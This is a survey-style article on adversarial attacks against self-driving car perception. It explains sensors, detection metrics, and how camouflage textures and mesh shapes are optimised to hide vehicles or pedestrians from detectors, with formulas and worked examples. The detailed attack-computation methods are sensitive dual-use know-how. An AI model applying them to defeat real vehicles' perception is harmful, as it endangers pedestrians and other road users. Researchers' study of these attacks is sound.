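# Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Perception: Cars, Pedestrians and Traffic Scenes

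## How a driving system perceives the road and how it can be attacked

Adversarial attacks on autonomous driving perception are deliberate changes to a road scene that make a self-driving car's software miss an object, misplace it or detect one that isn't there. They target the car's perception stack, the sensors and software that turn raw measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Attackers usually use an adversarial object, which is a physical object whose surface or shape has been optimised to make a perception model err. Examples can include a car with a computed paint pattern, a printed shirt, or an oddly shaped box on a roof rack. Unlike ordinary camouflage, which is meant to fool the human eye, an adversarial pattern is computed to fool a model and may be conspicuous to people.

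Research on the subject dates from 2017. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review) by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveys 53 papers. The earliest dismissed the danger to object detection in autonomous vehicles, but two papers in 2018 demonstrated physical attacks on camera systems. A newer *SoK* by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) covers 48 studies from 2019 to 2025. Most of the models in both reviews are from before 2025, so their counts describe the history of the field better than they describe the cars now on the road.

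*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune article from November, reports that Waymo provides more than half a million robotaxi rides a week. It also reports that across 270 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 93% fewer involving pedestrians. These crash figures come from ordinary traffic and do not measure how the cars respond to an attack.

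### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car will reach her in a little over two seconds. What it detects in that time depends on its sensors. For example, the research car used to record *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset that many attack papers use, carried six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars.

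A camera measures colour and brightness. Each of the nuScenes cameras takes 12 images a second at 1600 by 900 pixels. With a 70-degree field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 65 pixels high at 30 metres, which is enough to tell a pedestrian from a post. Distance is harder to judge, because a cardboard figure half as tall would appear the same height at 15 metres.

A LiDAR measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 30 metres away, because the pulse travels there and back. The result is a point cloud, a set of 3D points, accurate in this case to about 2 centimetres. The points are sparse because the nuScenes unit spreads only 32 beams over 40 degrees vertically, and at 30 metres just two or three cross the woman's body. Radar uses radio waves and has a longer range, up to 250 metres on this car. It measures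 speed directly from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes, but its returns are even sparser and it locates objects less precisely. The Doppler shift registers only motion towards or away from the sensor, so it is small for someone walking straight across the road.

Today's robotaxis carry many more sensors. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars for its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. Waymo (2026) announces the start of driverless operation with that system and describes a 17-megapixel camera, compared with about 1.4 megapixels for the nuScenes cameras.

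Next, a detector turns the measurements into boxes. For a camera image, it gives each box a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score, which estimates how likely the detection is to be correct. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, a 2024 survey by Chi, Msahli and colleagues, divides camera detectors into two families that recur throughout the attack literature. Single-stage detectors, such as the YOLO series, locate and classify objects in one pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region, which takes more computation but tends to be more accurate. With either type, the software drops every box whose score falls below a threshold. If the woman's box scores 0.83 and the threshold is 0.5, an attack must push the score below 0.5 to remove her from the list.

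A 2D detector draws its box on the image, which gives the woman's direction and apparent size. Driving also requires her position on the road, so a 3D detector outputs a box with a position in metres, a length, width and height, and a heading. LiDAR detectors do this from the point cloud. Camera-only systems can use a bird's-eye-view (BEV) detector, which extracts features from several camera images, projects them onto a shared map of the ground and finds objects there. A pattern that defeats a 2D detector in one image does not necessarily defeat a model that merges several views.

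Sensor fusion combines measurements from different sensors into one estimate. Khan and colleagues describe two main designs. Early fusion merges raw data or low-level features before the system produces any bounding boxes. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor, projects the LiDAR box onto the camera image, and pairs the two boxes if they overlap enough. Designers choose how the system treats an unpaired box. If the system requires the camera and LiDAR detections to match, it will miss a pedestrian whom an attack hides from either sensor. If it accepts a detection from either one, an attacker must fool both sensors to hide a pedestrian but only one to create a phantom pedestrian.

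Tracking then links the boxes from successive moments into a path with a speed and heading. In the two seconds before the car reaches the woman, each nuScenes camera captures about 25 images and the LiDAR completes more than 40 sweeps, so an attack that works in a single frame may have no effect. A prediction step uses the track to estimate where she will be next, a planner chooses the car's path and speed, and the control system applies the brakes.

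A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how little time a driving system can have to detect a pedestrian and brake. A nine-year-old crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles, into the path of a Waymo travelling at 17 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), records that the car braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph and states that the software detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge from behind a tall SUV. No attack was involved. At 17 mph a car covers nearly four metres in half a second, so in a scene like this an attack would not have to hide a pedestrian for long to be dangerous.

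The step-by-step chain also simplifies current practice. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from separate modules, such as one for pedestrian detection, to fewer, larger models. In the design described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one encoder fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time, and a decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The encoder still produces a list of objects, dozens per scene according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which also reports that Waymo tuned the encoder for speed in cases such as something appearing from behind a parked car. A separate validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, but it could help protect a pedestrian the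 encoder has missed only if it has some other record of her. Academic attacks mostly target single detectors with public code, so they provide evidence about only one component of such a system.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A hiding attack keeps the system from detecting a real object. Khan and colleagues find that hiding is the most prominent aim of attacks that use specially designed physical objects. A creation attack makes the system detect an object that is not there, which can cause the car to brake hard or stay stopped when nothing is blocking it.

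An attacker can also leave the object on the list and corrupt its entry. The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows the consequences of a wrong class, although no attack was involved. NTSB counted one LiDAR, eight radars and eleven cameras on the Uber test car that hit her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records that the system detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains how those two failures were linked. The label alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and whenever the system labelled her a vehicle or bicycle, it assumed she was travelling along the neighbouring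 lane, when she was walking across the road. The investigators named a safety operator distracted by her phone as the probable cause, and the system's design ruled out emergency braking. Still, the case shows that a car can detect a pedestrian in good time and plan for the wrong path because it has misclassified her.

The remaining goal is to make the system misjudge an object's distance or position. Camera systems are the natural target because they infer depth from appearance. One version, the move-in or move-out attack, shifts the tracked box off the real object, so that a car in the next lane appears to cut in or a car ahead appears to leave the lane.

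All of these are errors in a model's output, but an attacker presumably cares about what the car does. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) therefore defines its attack goals as making the vehicle stop or leave its lane.

How an attack is computed depends on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate how any small change to the input will affect the confidence score. A black-box attacker lacks the internals and has to probe the model from outside or compute the attack on a different model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, but papers define them differently. Shen and colleagues classify an attack that needs the model's confidence scores as grey-box, while *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a study in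 which pedestrians carry the attack, classifies knowledge of only inputs and outputs as black-box.

White-box attacks dominate the older literature, making up two thirds of the attacks in the 2022 review, compared with 9% for black-box attacks. Khan and colleagues find that black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar tend to assume inside knowledge of the model. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* defends that assumption by arguing that a car might run an open-source model whose weights anyone can download, but Chi and colleagues point out that the networks in commercial vehicles are confidential. A white-box result is best read as showing what a well-informed attacker could do to the particular model tested.

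### Pixels in a file, objects in the world

The first adversarial examples were edited image files. An attacker editing a file can alter any pixel, including sky and road, and usually keeps each change too small for a person to notice. On a street, the attacker controls only the surface, shape or position of an object, and the resulting pixels depend on the light, lens and viewing angle in each frame. Chi and colleagues list the ways an attack that works digitally can fail once printed: the printer loses colours, the pattern sits slightly out of place, the lighting changes, or the approaching car sees it from a new angle against a new background.

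Researchers therefore optimise an attack's average effect over many views and lighting conditions, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). They often use differentiable rendering, which calculates how a change to a 3D object alters each pixel. Paint changes what a camera records but barely affects the distances in a point cloud, while a change of shape affects both. Laser spoofing, radio interference and stickers on the car's own sensors form a separate field because they act on the sensors without changing objects in the scene.

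Testing a hiding attack in traffic is dangerous, so much of the work takes place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on Unreal Engine 4. Researchers can load a town, repaint a vehicle, move the camera and repeat the same drive hundreds of times. CARLA also permits closed-loop tests, in which the car's reactions change what its sensors record next. Replaying recorded data does not allow this, and Waymo likens it to stepping into a video in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. Khan and colleagues note that CARLA does not fully reproduce heavy rain or fog, or the way a printed pattern behaves on a real sign. Only 15 of the 48 studies they reviewed included any real-world test.

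### How researchers count success

A detector usually counts as having found an object, such as a pedestrian, if its predicted box overlaps the labeled box enough. This overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10-pixel boxes that share a 5-by-10 strip have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33. For 3D boxes, IoU uses volume instead of area. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) gives the minimum IoU for the Waymo Open Dataset as 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

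IoU penalises position errors more heavily for small objects. Seen from above, a car 4.5 metres long whose box sits 0.6 metres too far forward still has an IoU of 0.76 and counts as found. A pedestrian with a footprint 0.6 metres across, displaced by the same amount, has an IoU of zero. For this reason, Caesar and colleagues match boxes in nuScenes by the distance between their centres on the ground, with cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. At the 4-metre cut-off, a box that an attack has moved by three metres still counts as a correct detection, so a paper on wrong-distance attacks also needs the position error, which the benchmark reports separately. nuScenes also limits scoring by range, to 50 metres for vehicles and 40 metres for pedestrians, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

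Average precision (AP) measures a detector's performance over a whole dataset. Precision is the share of its boxes that are right, recall is the share of real objects it finds, and AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold falls. If there are four pedestrians and the detector outputs four boxes that are, from most to least confident, right, right, wrong and right, precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75, the missed pedestrian adds 0, and AP is 2.75/4, or about 0.69. Details vary by benchmark; nuScenes, for example, discards the part of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%. Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over classes and, in nuScenes, over the four distances as well. An attack paper may report how far mAP falls, but a moving car uses a single threshold, and the fall does not show whether the confidence for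 a given pedestrian stayed above it.

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect, but definitions differ. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 80 of 100 frames when she wears a plain coat. When she wears an adversarial coat, it finds her in only 20 frames, all among those 80. The success rate is 80% if every frame without a detection counts, but 75% if only the 80 frames in which the detector originally found her count, since it missed her in 60 of them. Counting whole approaches instead of frames can change the result further. If the 100 frames come from ten approaches and each contains two of the 20 detections, the success rate is 0%, because the coat never hid her for an entire approach.

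## How adversarial textures and shapes are computed

An attack on a detector uses many of the same calculations as its training. During training, software compares the detector's output with the correct boxes, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the colours or shape of an object in the scene until the detector errs. Both processes use the gradient, a list of numbers giving how much the result would change if each adjustable value changed slightly.

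The gradient of a camera detector's confidence score is first computed with respect to the image pixels, which someone painting a car cannot set directly. The attacker needs to know how the score depends on the paint. Differentiable rendering makes it possible to calculate this by carrying the gradient from the pixels back to the car's paint and bodywork.

### The optimisation loop

A typical run begins with a mesh of the car and a starting texture, perhaps plain grey. The texture is a flat image whose pixels are called texels. The renderer wraps the texture around the mesh and draws the car from a chosen distance and angle against a street scene. To get enough variety, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, placed a virtual car at 80 spots in eight CARLA towns and recorded it from many directions.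 Their method, PAV-Camou, used 6,336 images from 72 of the spots to compute the texture, and they kept 704 images from the other eight spots for testing.

The detector then processes the images, and the software reduces its output to a loss, a single number that the attack tries to lower. In a hiding attack, the loss comes from the confidence scores, which can be combined in different ways. PAV-Camou averages the scores of the detected boxes. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes the score of the box that best overlaps the real car. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018), an attack on shapes, takes the highest score that any box gives the target class. If three boxes on the same car score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their average is 0.4, below a threshold of 0.5, but the detector still reports the car because of the first box. Using the maximum avoids this problem, but the gradient then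 comes from only one box at a time.

The software works backwards from the loss through the detector to the pixels, then through the renderer to the texels. It moves each texel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, clips the result to the range of valid colours, and repeats the process with new views, often thousands of times.

Some methods move each texel in proportion to its gradient, while others use only the gradient's sign and move every texel by the same amount. The choice of update rule may matter little. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for testing such attacks in simulation, compared four update rules across 86 combinations of object, camera path, weather and detector. It counted an attack as successful if average precision for the object fell below 0.5. The four rules succeeded in 41% to 57% of cases, and the differences were not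 statistically significant.

### One texture point in two views

A texel on a car door has a brightness between 0 and 1. Its coverage is the fraction of a pixel's colour that it supplies. This might be 0.5 in a close view and 0.2 in a more distant one, where more neighbouring texels share the pixel.

Suppose the gradient is +0.40 at the first pixel and −0.10 at the second. Brightening the first pixel slightly would raise the loss by 0.40 times the change, and brightening the second would lower it by 0.10 times the change. By the chain rule, the texel's effect in each view is the pixel's gradient multiplied by the coverage:

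close view: 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20

distant view: −0.10 × 0.2 = −0.02

mean: (0.20 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.09

The mean is positive, so the texel should get darker. With a step size of 0.1, it darkens by 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, or about two levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale. This lowers the loss by about 0.0018 in the close view and raises it by about 0.0002 in the distant one. After thousands of such steps, the texture is a compromise between views, and in some of them it may work less well than a texture computed for that view alone.

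In a full calculation, a texel may contribute to several pixels in each image, and the software adds these contributions up. A texel that appears in no image has a gradient of zero. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a virtual sphere, where the pattern changed significantly only on the side facing the camera. If the back of a car never appears in the images, that part keeps its starting colours and gives no protection against a camera behind the car.

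### Averaging over views and lighting

The mean in the example is a two-view version of Expectation over Transformation. In 2017 Lu and colleagues dismissed the danger to autonomous vehicles because patterns computed for one picture often failed from other angles and distances. In the same year Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the changes of view inside the optimisation. Their method looks for an altered texture x′ that maximises

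E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original texture, and t is a random transformation, such as rendering the object from a new angle and in new light. P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class y. The function d measures the visible difference in colour, λ sets the weight of that difference, and E is the average over all the transformations the attacker wants to cover. The attacker can't compute that average exactly, so each step estimates it from a new random sample of transformations.

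To get gradients, Athalye and colleagues wrote the rendered image as Mx + b for a fixed pose and lighting, where x is the texture, M gives how much each texel contributes to each pixel, and b is the background. The coverages of 0.5 and 0.2 above are entries in tables like M. The researchers modified an ordinary renderer to output which texel lay behind each pixel, and recalculated M and b for every new pose.

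In simulation, they tested 200 pairs of an object and a randomly chosen wrong class. On average, the classifier gave the chosen class in 83.4% of random views. They also 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and was right in ten. It recognised prints without the adversarial texture every time.

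The turtle experiment showed that a solid object can fool a model from many sides, but the test was much easier than one on a street would be. The model, Inception-v3 from 2015, labels a whole image and does not have to locate objects in it. Camera distance varied by only a fifth during the optimisation, whereas a pedestrian's apparent size grows sixfold as a car approaches from 30 metres to 5. To hide an object from a detector, researchers still average over sampled conditions, but they replace the classifier's probability with a detection loss and vary distance, height, direction and sometimes weather.

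Athalye and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen range, and that a wider range generally requires a more visible change to the texture. *ALLUDE* provides newer evidence for this trade-off. Attacks succeeded in 78% of configurations with a fixed, raised camera but in only 20% when the camera flew past the object at varying distances and angles. Each camera path had at most 20 configurations, so these percentages are rough.

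Averaging can also hide failures. For example, one texture might lower a car's confidence score to 0.1 in nine views but leave it at 0.9 in the tenth, for a mean of 0.18, while another gives 0.3 in all ten. The first has the better average for the attacker, but only the second keeps the car below a threshold of 0.5 in every view. Lou and colleagues mapped where three earlier car attacks failed and found that the failures clustered at similar camera angles. They attribute this to the car's geometry and its unpainted parts, which make some views hard to attack with any pattern.

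Their remedy is to practise on the hard views. The software divides the possible combinations of angle, distance and light into bins, keeps a running score of how badly the attack does in each, and samples high-scoring bins more often:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

P(i) is the chance of choosing bin i, sᵢ is its score, and τ controls how strongly the scores matter. A bin that scores τ higher than another is chosen about 2.7 times as often. Lou and colleagues argue that this sampling is equivalent to minimising a smooth upper bound on the worst loss. The equivalence requires the scores to equal the current losses, but the method uses running averages of past losses, so it is better understood as an approximation.

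### Moving the surface instead of the paint

The same loop can change an object's shape. Hull, Kira and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks Using Differentiable Rendering*, a survey, date the first widely cited differentiable renderer to 2014 and the first attacks built on one to 2019. One of these was the work of Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, which first appeared as a preprint the year before. They update the corner points, or vertices, of a mesh by the rule

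V ← V − γ · (∂C/∂I) · (∂I/∂N) · (∂N/∂V)

V is the list of vertex positions, γ the step size, C the cost function that the attack reduces, and I the image. N contains the normals, which are the directions the triangles face. The terms, read from right to left, describe how moving a vertex tilts the triangles around it, which changes how much light they reflect towards the camera, and so changes the pixel values and the cost function.

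Pushing the top corner of a 10-centimetre-high triangle out by 1 millimetre tilts its surface by about 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees. If the surface is matte and the light arrives at 60 degrees to the normal, a tilt away from the light darkens it by about 0.0087 on a scale where a surface facing the light has a brightness of 1. With the earlier pixel gradient of +0.40, the loss falls by about 0.0035. On a triangle only 1 centimetre high, the same push would tilt the surface ten times as much. A finely divided mesh lets an attack alter the shading with tiny movements, but its surface can easily become rough and spiky.

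Liu, Tao and colleagues simplified the physics to make these derivatives quick to compute. Their renderer assumes matte materials, distant light sources and light that bounces only once before reaching the camera. It also ignores changes in which surfaces are visible, so its gradient omits how moving a vertex would change an object's outline.

Shapes computed this way worked poorly from new angles. A shape optimised for one view fooled an image classifier in 0.6% of other views, and one optimised for five views did so in 3.6%. Altering the lighting instead of the shape raised these rates to 29.4% and 64.2%, but an attacker on a street has little control over daylight.

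*MeshAdv* had more success by testing within a narrower range. Xiao and colleagues gave their objects a uniform colour, so that only the shape could mislead the classifier, and counted an attack as successful when the classifier output the wrong class they had chosen. With the camera and lighting fixed, nearly every attack succeeded. They then optimised shapes over 15 camera directions and tested them from 20 new directions within the same range. The success rate was 79% when the range spanned 15 degrees and 48% when it spanned 60. When they optimised over only five directions, those rates fell to 67% and 28%. People shown the altered objects for two seconds still chose the correct label from two options in 99% of trials. The surface moved most in strongly curved areas close to the camera, such as edges, where a small shift has a large effect on the shading.

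Xiao and colleagues also object that the results of Liu, Tao and colleagues are hard to interpret, because the weakness might lie in the custom-made renderer and not in the classifier. The objection applies in part to *MeshAdv* itself. When the researchers redrew their shapes in Mitsuba, a more realistic renderer, with the same camera and lights, only about 60% still caused any error, and hardly any produced the intended class. For an unfamiliar renderer, they estimated the camera position from the object's silhouette, then the lighting from its brightness, and recomputed the shape with small random variations in both. In one demonstration, this made a classifier label an airliner in a Mitsuba image as a hammerhead shark. These success rates all come from rendered images, and the models date from 2018 or earlier.

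### Keeping the result smooth and printable

Researchers add penalties to the loss because the optimisation otherwise tends to produce noise, with neighbouring texels taking unrelated colours. A printer cannot reproduce such noise faithfully, and a distant camera blends the colours into a single pixel, where they cancel out.

Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring texels. PAV-Camou uses the squared version:

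Σ [ (T(i,j) − T(i+1,j))² + (T(i,j) − T(i,j+1))² ]

T(i,j) is the colour of the texel in row i and column j. A jump from black (0) to white (1) between two neighbours adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change spread over ten equal steps adds 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the penalty favours soft patches over speckle. In simulation, adding the penalty lowered the attack success rate against Faster R-CNN only from 90.7% to 89.8%, and raised it slightly against four of the five other detectors. An attack usually counts as successful in the paper if the confidence score is below 50%.

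The non-printability score deals with colour. In the form that Sharif and colleagues introduced in 2016 for printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition, it compares each pixel p̂ with the set of colours p that a printer can produce:

Σ over pixels of Π over printable colours |p̂ − p|

The product is zero if the pixel matches any printable colour. For a printer limited to greys of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 scores 0, while one of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. This penalty assumes that the printer produces the same colours every time. Athalye and colleagues found that the colours of their 3D prints varied from one print to the next, so they instead added random colour errors to the transformations and searched for a texture that remained adversarial despite them.

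For shapes, the usual counterpart is Laplacian smoothing. The version in *MeshAdv* adds up

Σ over vertices i, Σ over neighbours q of ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖²

where Δv is how far a vertex has moved from its original position. A vertex that sticks out alone differs from all its neighbours and costs a lot, while a patch that moves together costs almost nothing except at its rim. Because the formula compares movements and not positions, it leaves the sharp edges of the original object intact.

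A smooth, printable pattern can still look very strange on a car. Requiring it to look natural as well weakens the attack much more than requiring it to be smooth and printable. In a test with a model car, Faster R-CNN detected the car in 9.1% of video frames with the ordinary PAV-Camou pattern and in 64.8% with a more natural-looking version.

### Wrapping a flat pattern around an object

The simplest way to cover a car is to repeat one square of pattern over the whole body, as the 2019 attack CAMOU does. ACTIVE, from 2023, projects its pattern along three perpendicular axes, so it can cover cars of different shapes without a separate layout for each. A repeated pattern is also convenient to print, since any length of the same sheet will do. However, the same pattern has to work everywhere on the car, which Liu, Yan and colleagues point out is difficult because a car looks very different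 from the front and the side.

A UV map gives every part of the surface its own place in the flat image, like the pieces of a sewing pattern. The optimisation can then put one design on the bonnet and another on the door. But a curved panel cannot lie flat without stretching, so the printed design may not match the computed one. Some earlier attacks avoided the map by colouring the mesh triangles directly, with the same number of pixels for each triangle. A large triangle on the door then holds no more detail than a tiny one on the trim, and this method produces no flat sheet to print.

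Liu, Yan and colleagues reduced the stretching by adjusting the map in 3D modelling software before the attack began. They tested the effect by sticking printed patterns to a 1:20 model car on a turntable and counting the video frames in which a detector found the car. Faster R-CNN detected it in 9.1% of frames with the adjustment and 45.5% without it. For YOLOv3, the figures were 1.1% and 79.5%, but these should be interpreted with care because YOLOv3 found the unpainted model car in only 62.5% of frames. All the percentages are consistent with a sample of 88 frames, which would be small for a comparison between many methods.

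Neural rendering replaces the geometric calculation with a trained network that predicts the effect of the paint. CAMOU's network predicted the detector's score directly, because the simulator that drew the car could not supply gradients. Later methods predict the appearance of the painted car, and RAUCA (2024) adds features of the surroundings so that this appearance changes with weather and light. Such networks can imitate effects that a simple renderer leaves out. Liu, Tao and colleagues warn that learned renderers are biased towards the scenes in their training data, and that imperfect learning makes their gradients inaccurate. An attack might then exploit an error in the network that would not appear in real camera images.

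### Getting the light and materials right

Mesh renderers remain the standard tool because they are fast and give direct control over texture and vertices. The widely used PyTorch3D simplifies reflections to keep the calculation differentiable. Mitsuba traces rays of light and produces more realistic images, but it has no traffic, moving people or complex weather. Simulators such as CARLA include all three but cannot supply gradients.

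Many researchers have worked around this gap by running the simulator with a plain coloured placeholder on the object, finding the placeholder's corners in each image, and pasting the adversarial pattern over it. Phute, Hull and colleagues show that such a pattern can fail once it is rendered as part of the scene, because shadows and lighting change its appearance. Pasting is also imprecise. According to *ALLUDE*, an error of a couple of pixels in the corners can make the pattern look drastically different from frame to frame, which leads evaluations to overestimate the attack.

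PAV-Camou, published in 2025, combines two renderers in each image. CARLA draws the street and the unpainted parts of the car, including windows and wheels, with realistic reflections. PyTorch3D draws the painted panels from the same position, and a mask joins the two:

final image = painted panels × P + CARLA image × (1 − P)

P is 1 where there is adversarial paint and 0 elsewhere. The gradient flows only through the first term. Without CARLA in the optimisation, Faster R-CNN found the model car in 50% of frames instead of 9.1%. The realistic surroundings evidently help the attack, at least on this small test. But the paint still comes from the simpler renderer, so the computation does not include a true reflection of the street in a glossy door.

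UNDREAM, a system built by Phute, Hull and colleagues, renders the adversarial texture inside the simulator as well. Unreal Engine draws the complete scene, the detector processes that image, and the software passes the gradient to a matching scene in Mitsuba, which updates the texture. The new texture then goes back into Unreal Engine for the next round. Light and weather therefore affect how the texture appears in the detector's input. The gradient is still approximate, since Mitsuba reproduces the positions of the camera and object but not everything else in the scene. *Tex3D* (2026) uses a similar design to attack models that control robots from camera images, and its paired renderers produced images almost identical to the original simulator's.

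Other methods start from photographs, without modelling an object by hand. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that takes a position and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the software adds up these values along a line of sight, and every step is differentiable. A NeRF can reproduce a real car or street from photographs, but Lou and colleagues describe the technique as slow and memory-intensive, with limited visual accuracy. Speed matters because an attack redraws the scene thousands of times.

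3D Gaussian splatting is faster. It represents an object as many soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. The renderer projects them onto the image and blends them in order of depth. In the standard version, an ellipsoid's colour can vary with the viewing direction to record highlights and reflections from the original photographs.

That convenience is a flaw in an attack, because the optimisation can give the same spot one colour from the front and another from the side, which no ordinary paint can do. Lou and colleagues' earlier method had this problem. *R-PGA* instead stores the surface's inherent colour separately from its roughness, metallic quality and orientation, and recalculates the lighting for each view. The attack changes only the inherent colour, so it produces a single printable pattern.

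Separating a surface's color from the lighting on it is hard with few photographs. When the researchers tried to reconstruct a whole outdoor scene, the reconstruction failed because the scene's edges appeared in too few images. They therefore reconstruct only the car and use an image-translation model to adjust the background to the new lighting. They trained that model on images from the CARLA simulator, so the background may have some of the artificial look they were trying to avoid.

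Researchers disagree about how much of the gap between attacks' performance in simulation and on the street remains. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that renderers based on optical physics have largely solved the problem of robustness, and that transfer to other models is now the main obstacle. Results from *R-PGA* are consistent with the claim about transfer. Its texture, computed on YOLOv3, cut that detector's average precision for cars from 0.53 to 0.02, but cut that of DINO, a newer model, only from 0.90 to 0.74.

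A texture that hides a car from a detector at one camera position can be much less effective at others. *ALLUDE* placed its own texture and three published ones on the same virtual car and ran the detector DETR. Its own texture and RAUCA, one of the published three, reduced average precision to zero in all nine weather conditions from one fixed camera position. Averaged over four other camera paths, three of them moving, average precision was 0.71 for its own texture and 0.46 for RAUCA. The zeros are also partly due to poor visibility, since a random pattern reduced average precision to zero at night.

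## Vehicle textures that defeat cameras

The best recent camouflage textures hide a virtual car in nearly every simulated view if the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. They work less well on unfamiliar detectors, when seen from the height of another car's camera, and when printed. Much of the research since 2025 tries to fix these weaknesses. Some of it also shifts from single-image detectors to models that combine images from several cameras, estimate distance or describe the scene in words.

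### From CAMOU to RAUCA

The early attacks targeted detectors from before 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still use them as baselines. CAMOU, from 2019, tested patterns on a simulated car and used its score-predicting network to find better ones. Lou and colleagues describe another early attack that searched with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best patterns from each round and recombines them.

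The full-coverage camouflage attack (FCA, 2022) replaced this trial and error with a differentiable renderer. It also covered the whole car, because smaller patterns fail when something blocks them or when the car is far away. FCA's renderer left out shadows and other effects of the surroundings, so DTA, published the same year, trained a network to reproduce them. ACTIVE (2023) used a projection that allowed the same pattern to be applied to different cars. All of these attacks remained sensitive to light and weather, so RAUCA (2024) included both in the optimisation.

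*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang et al., 2025) compared the last four textures on the same virtual Audi. At sunset, YOLOv3 detected the plain car with an average precision of 90%, which fell to 53% with FCA, 54% with DTA, 32% with ACTIVE and 13% with RAUCA. With RAUCA, it was higher at noon (30%) and at night (27%), so modelling the weather reduced the problem but did not remove it.

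### The height of the camera

These averages cover eight camera heights, from level with the car to 60 degrees above it. YOLOv3 detected the FCA car with an average precision of 93% from level, close to the 98% for plain paint, but only 3% from 60 degrees. For RAUCA, the figure fell from 39% to zero. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to parts without camouflage, such as the tyres, which are visible to a low camera but not to a high one. The detector was also worse at finding a plain car from high up, with an average precision of only 45%.

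A camera 1.5 metres above the road points down by only about 3 degrees when it looks at the middle of a car 15 metres away. Low angles therefore matter most for driving, and averaging over all eight angles makes a texture look more effective than it would be in traffic.

Liang and colleagues' own method addresses two ways that views interfere with one another during optimisation. One comes from differences in camera distance. A nearby camera samples the texture densely, so most visible texels receive a gradient. From farther away, the car covers fewer pixels and many texels receive none, which leaves updated and untouched texels side by side. To correct this, gradient calibration copies each gradient to the nearest untouched texels within a set radius.

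The other problem is that one view may call for a brighter texel and another for a darker one. The method sorts the views by loss, with the hardest first, and removes from each later gradient whatever overlaps with the earlier ones. For two views the rule is

g₂′ = g₂ − [(g₂ · g₁) / (g₁ · g₁)] g₁

where g₁ is the gradient from the harder view and g₂ the gradient from the easier one. Suppose there are only two texels, with g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), so that the views disagree about the first texel. A plain average gives (0.5, 0.5). With the overlap removed, g₂ becomes (0, 1) and the average becomes (1, 0.5). A small step against this new average lowers the hard view's loss twice as fast as before. It also raises the easy view's loss, which the plain average would have left unchanged. In this example the rule settles the conflict in favour of the view where the attack is doing worst.

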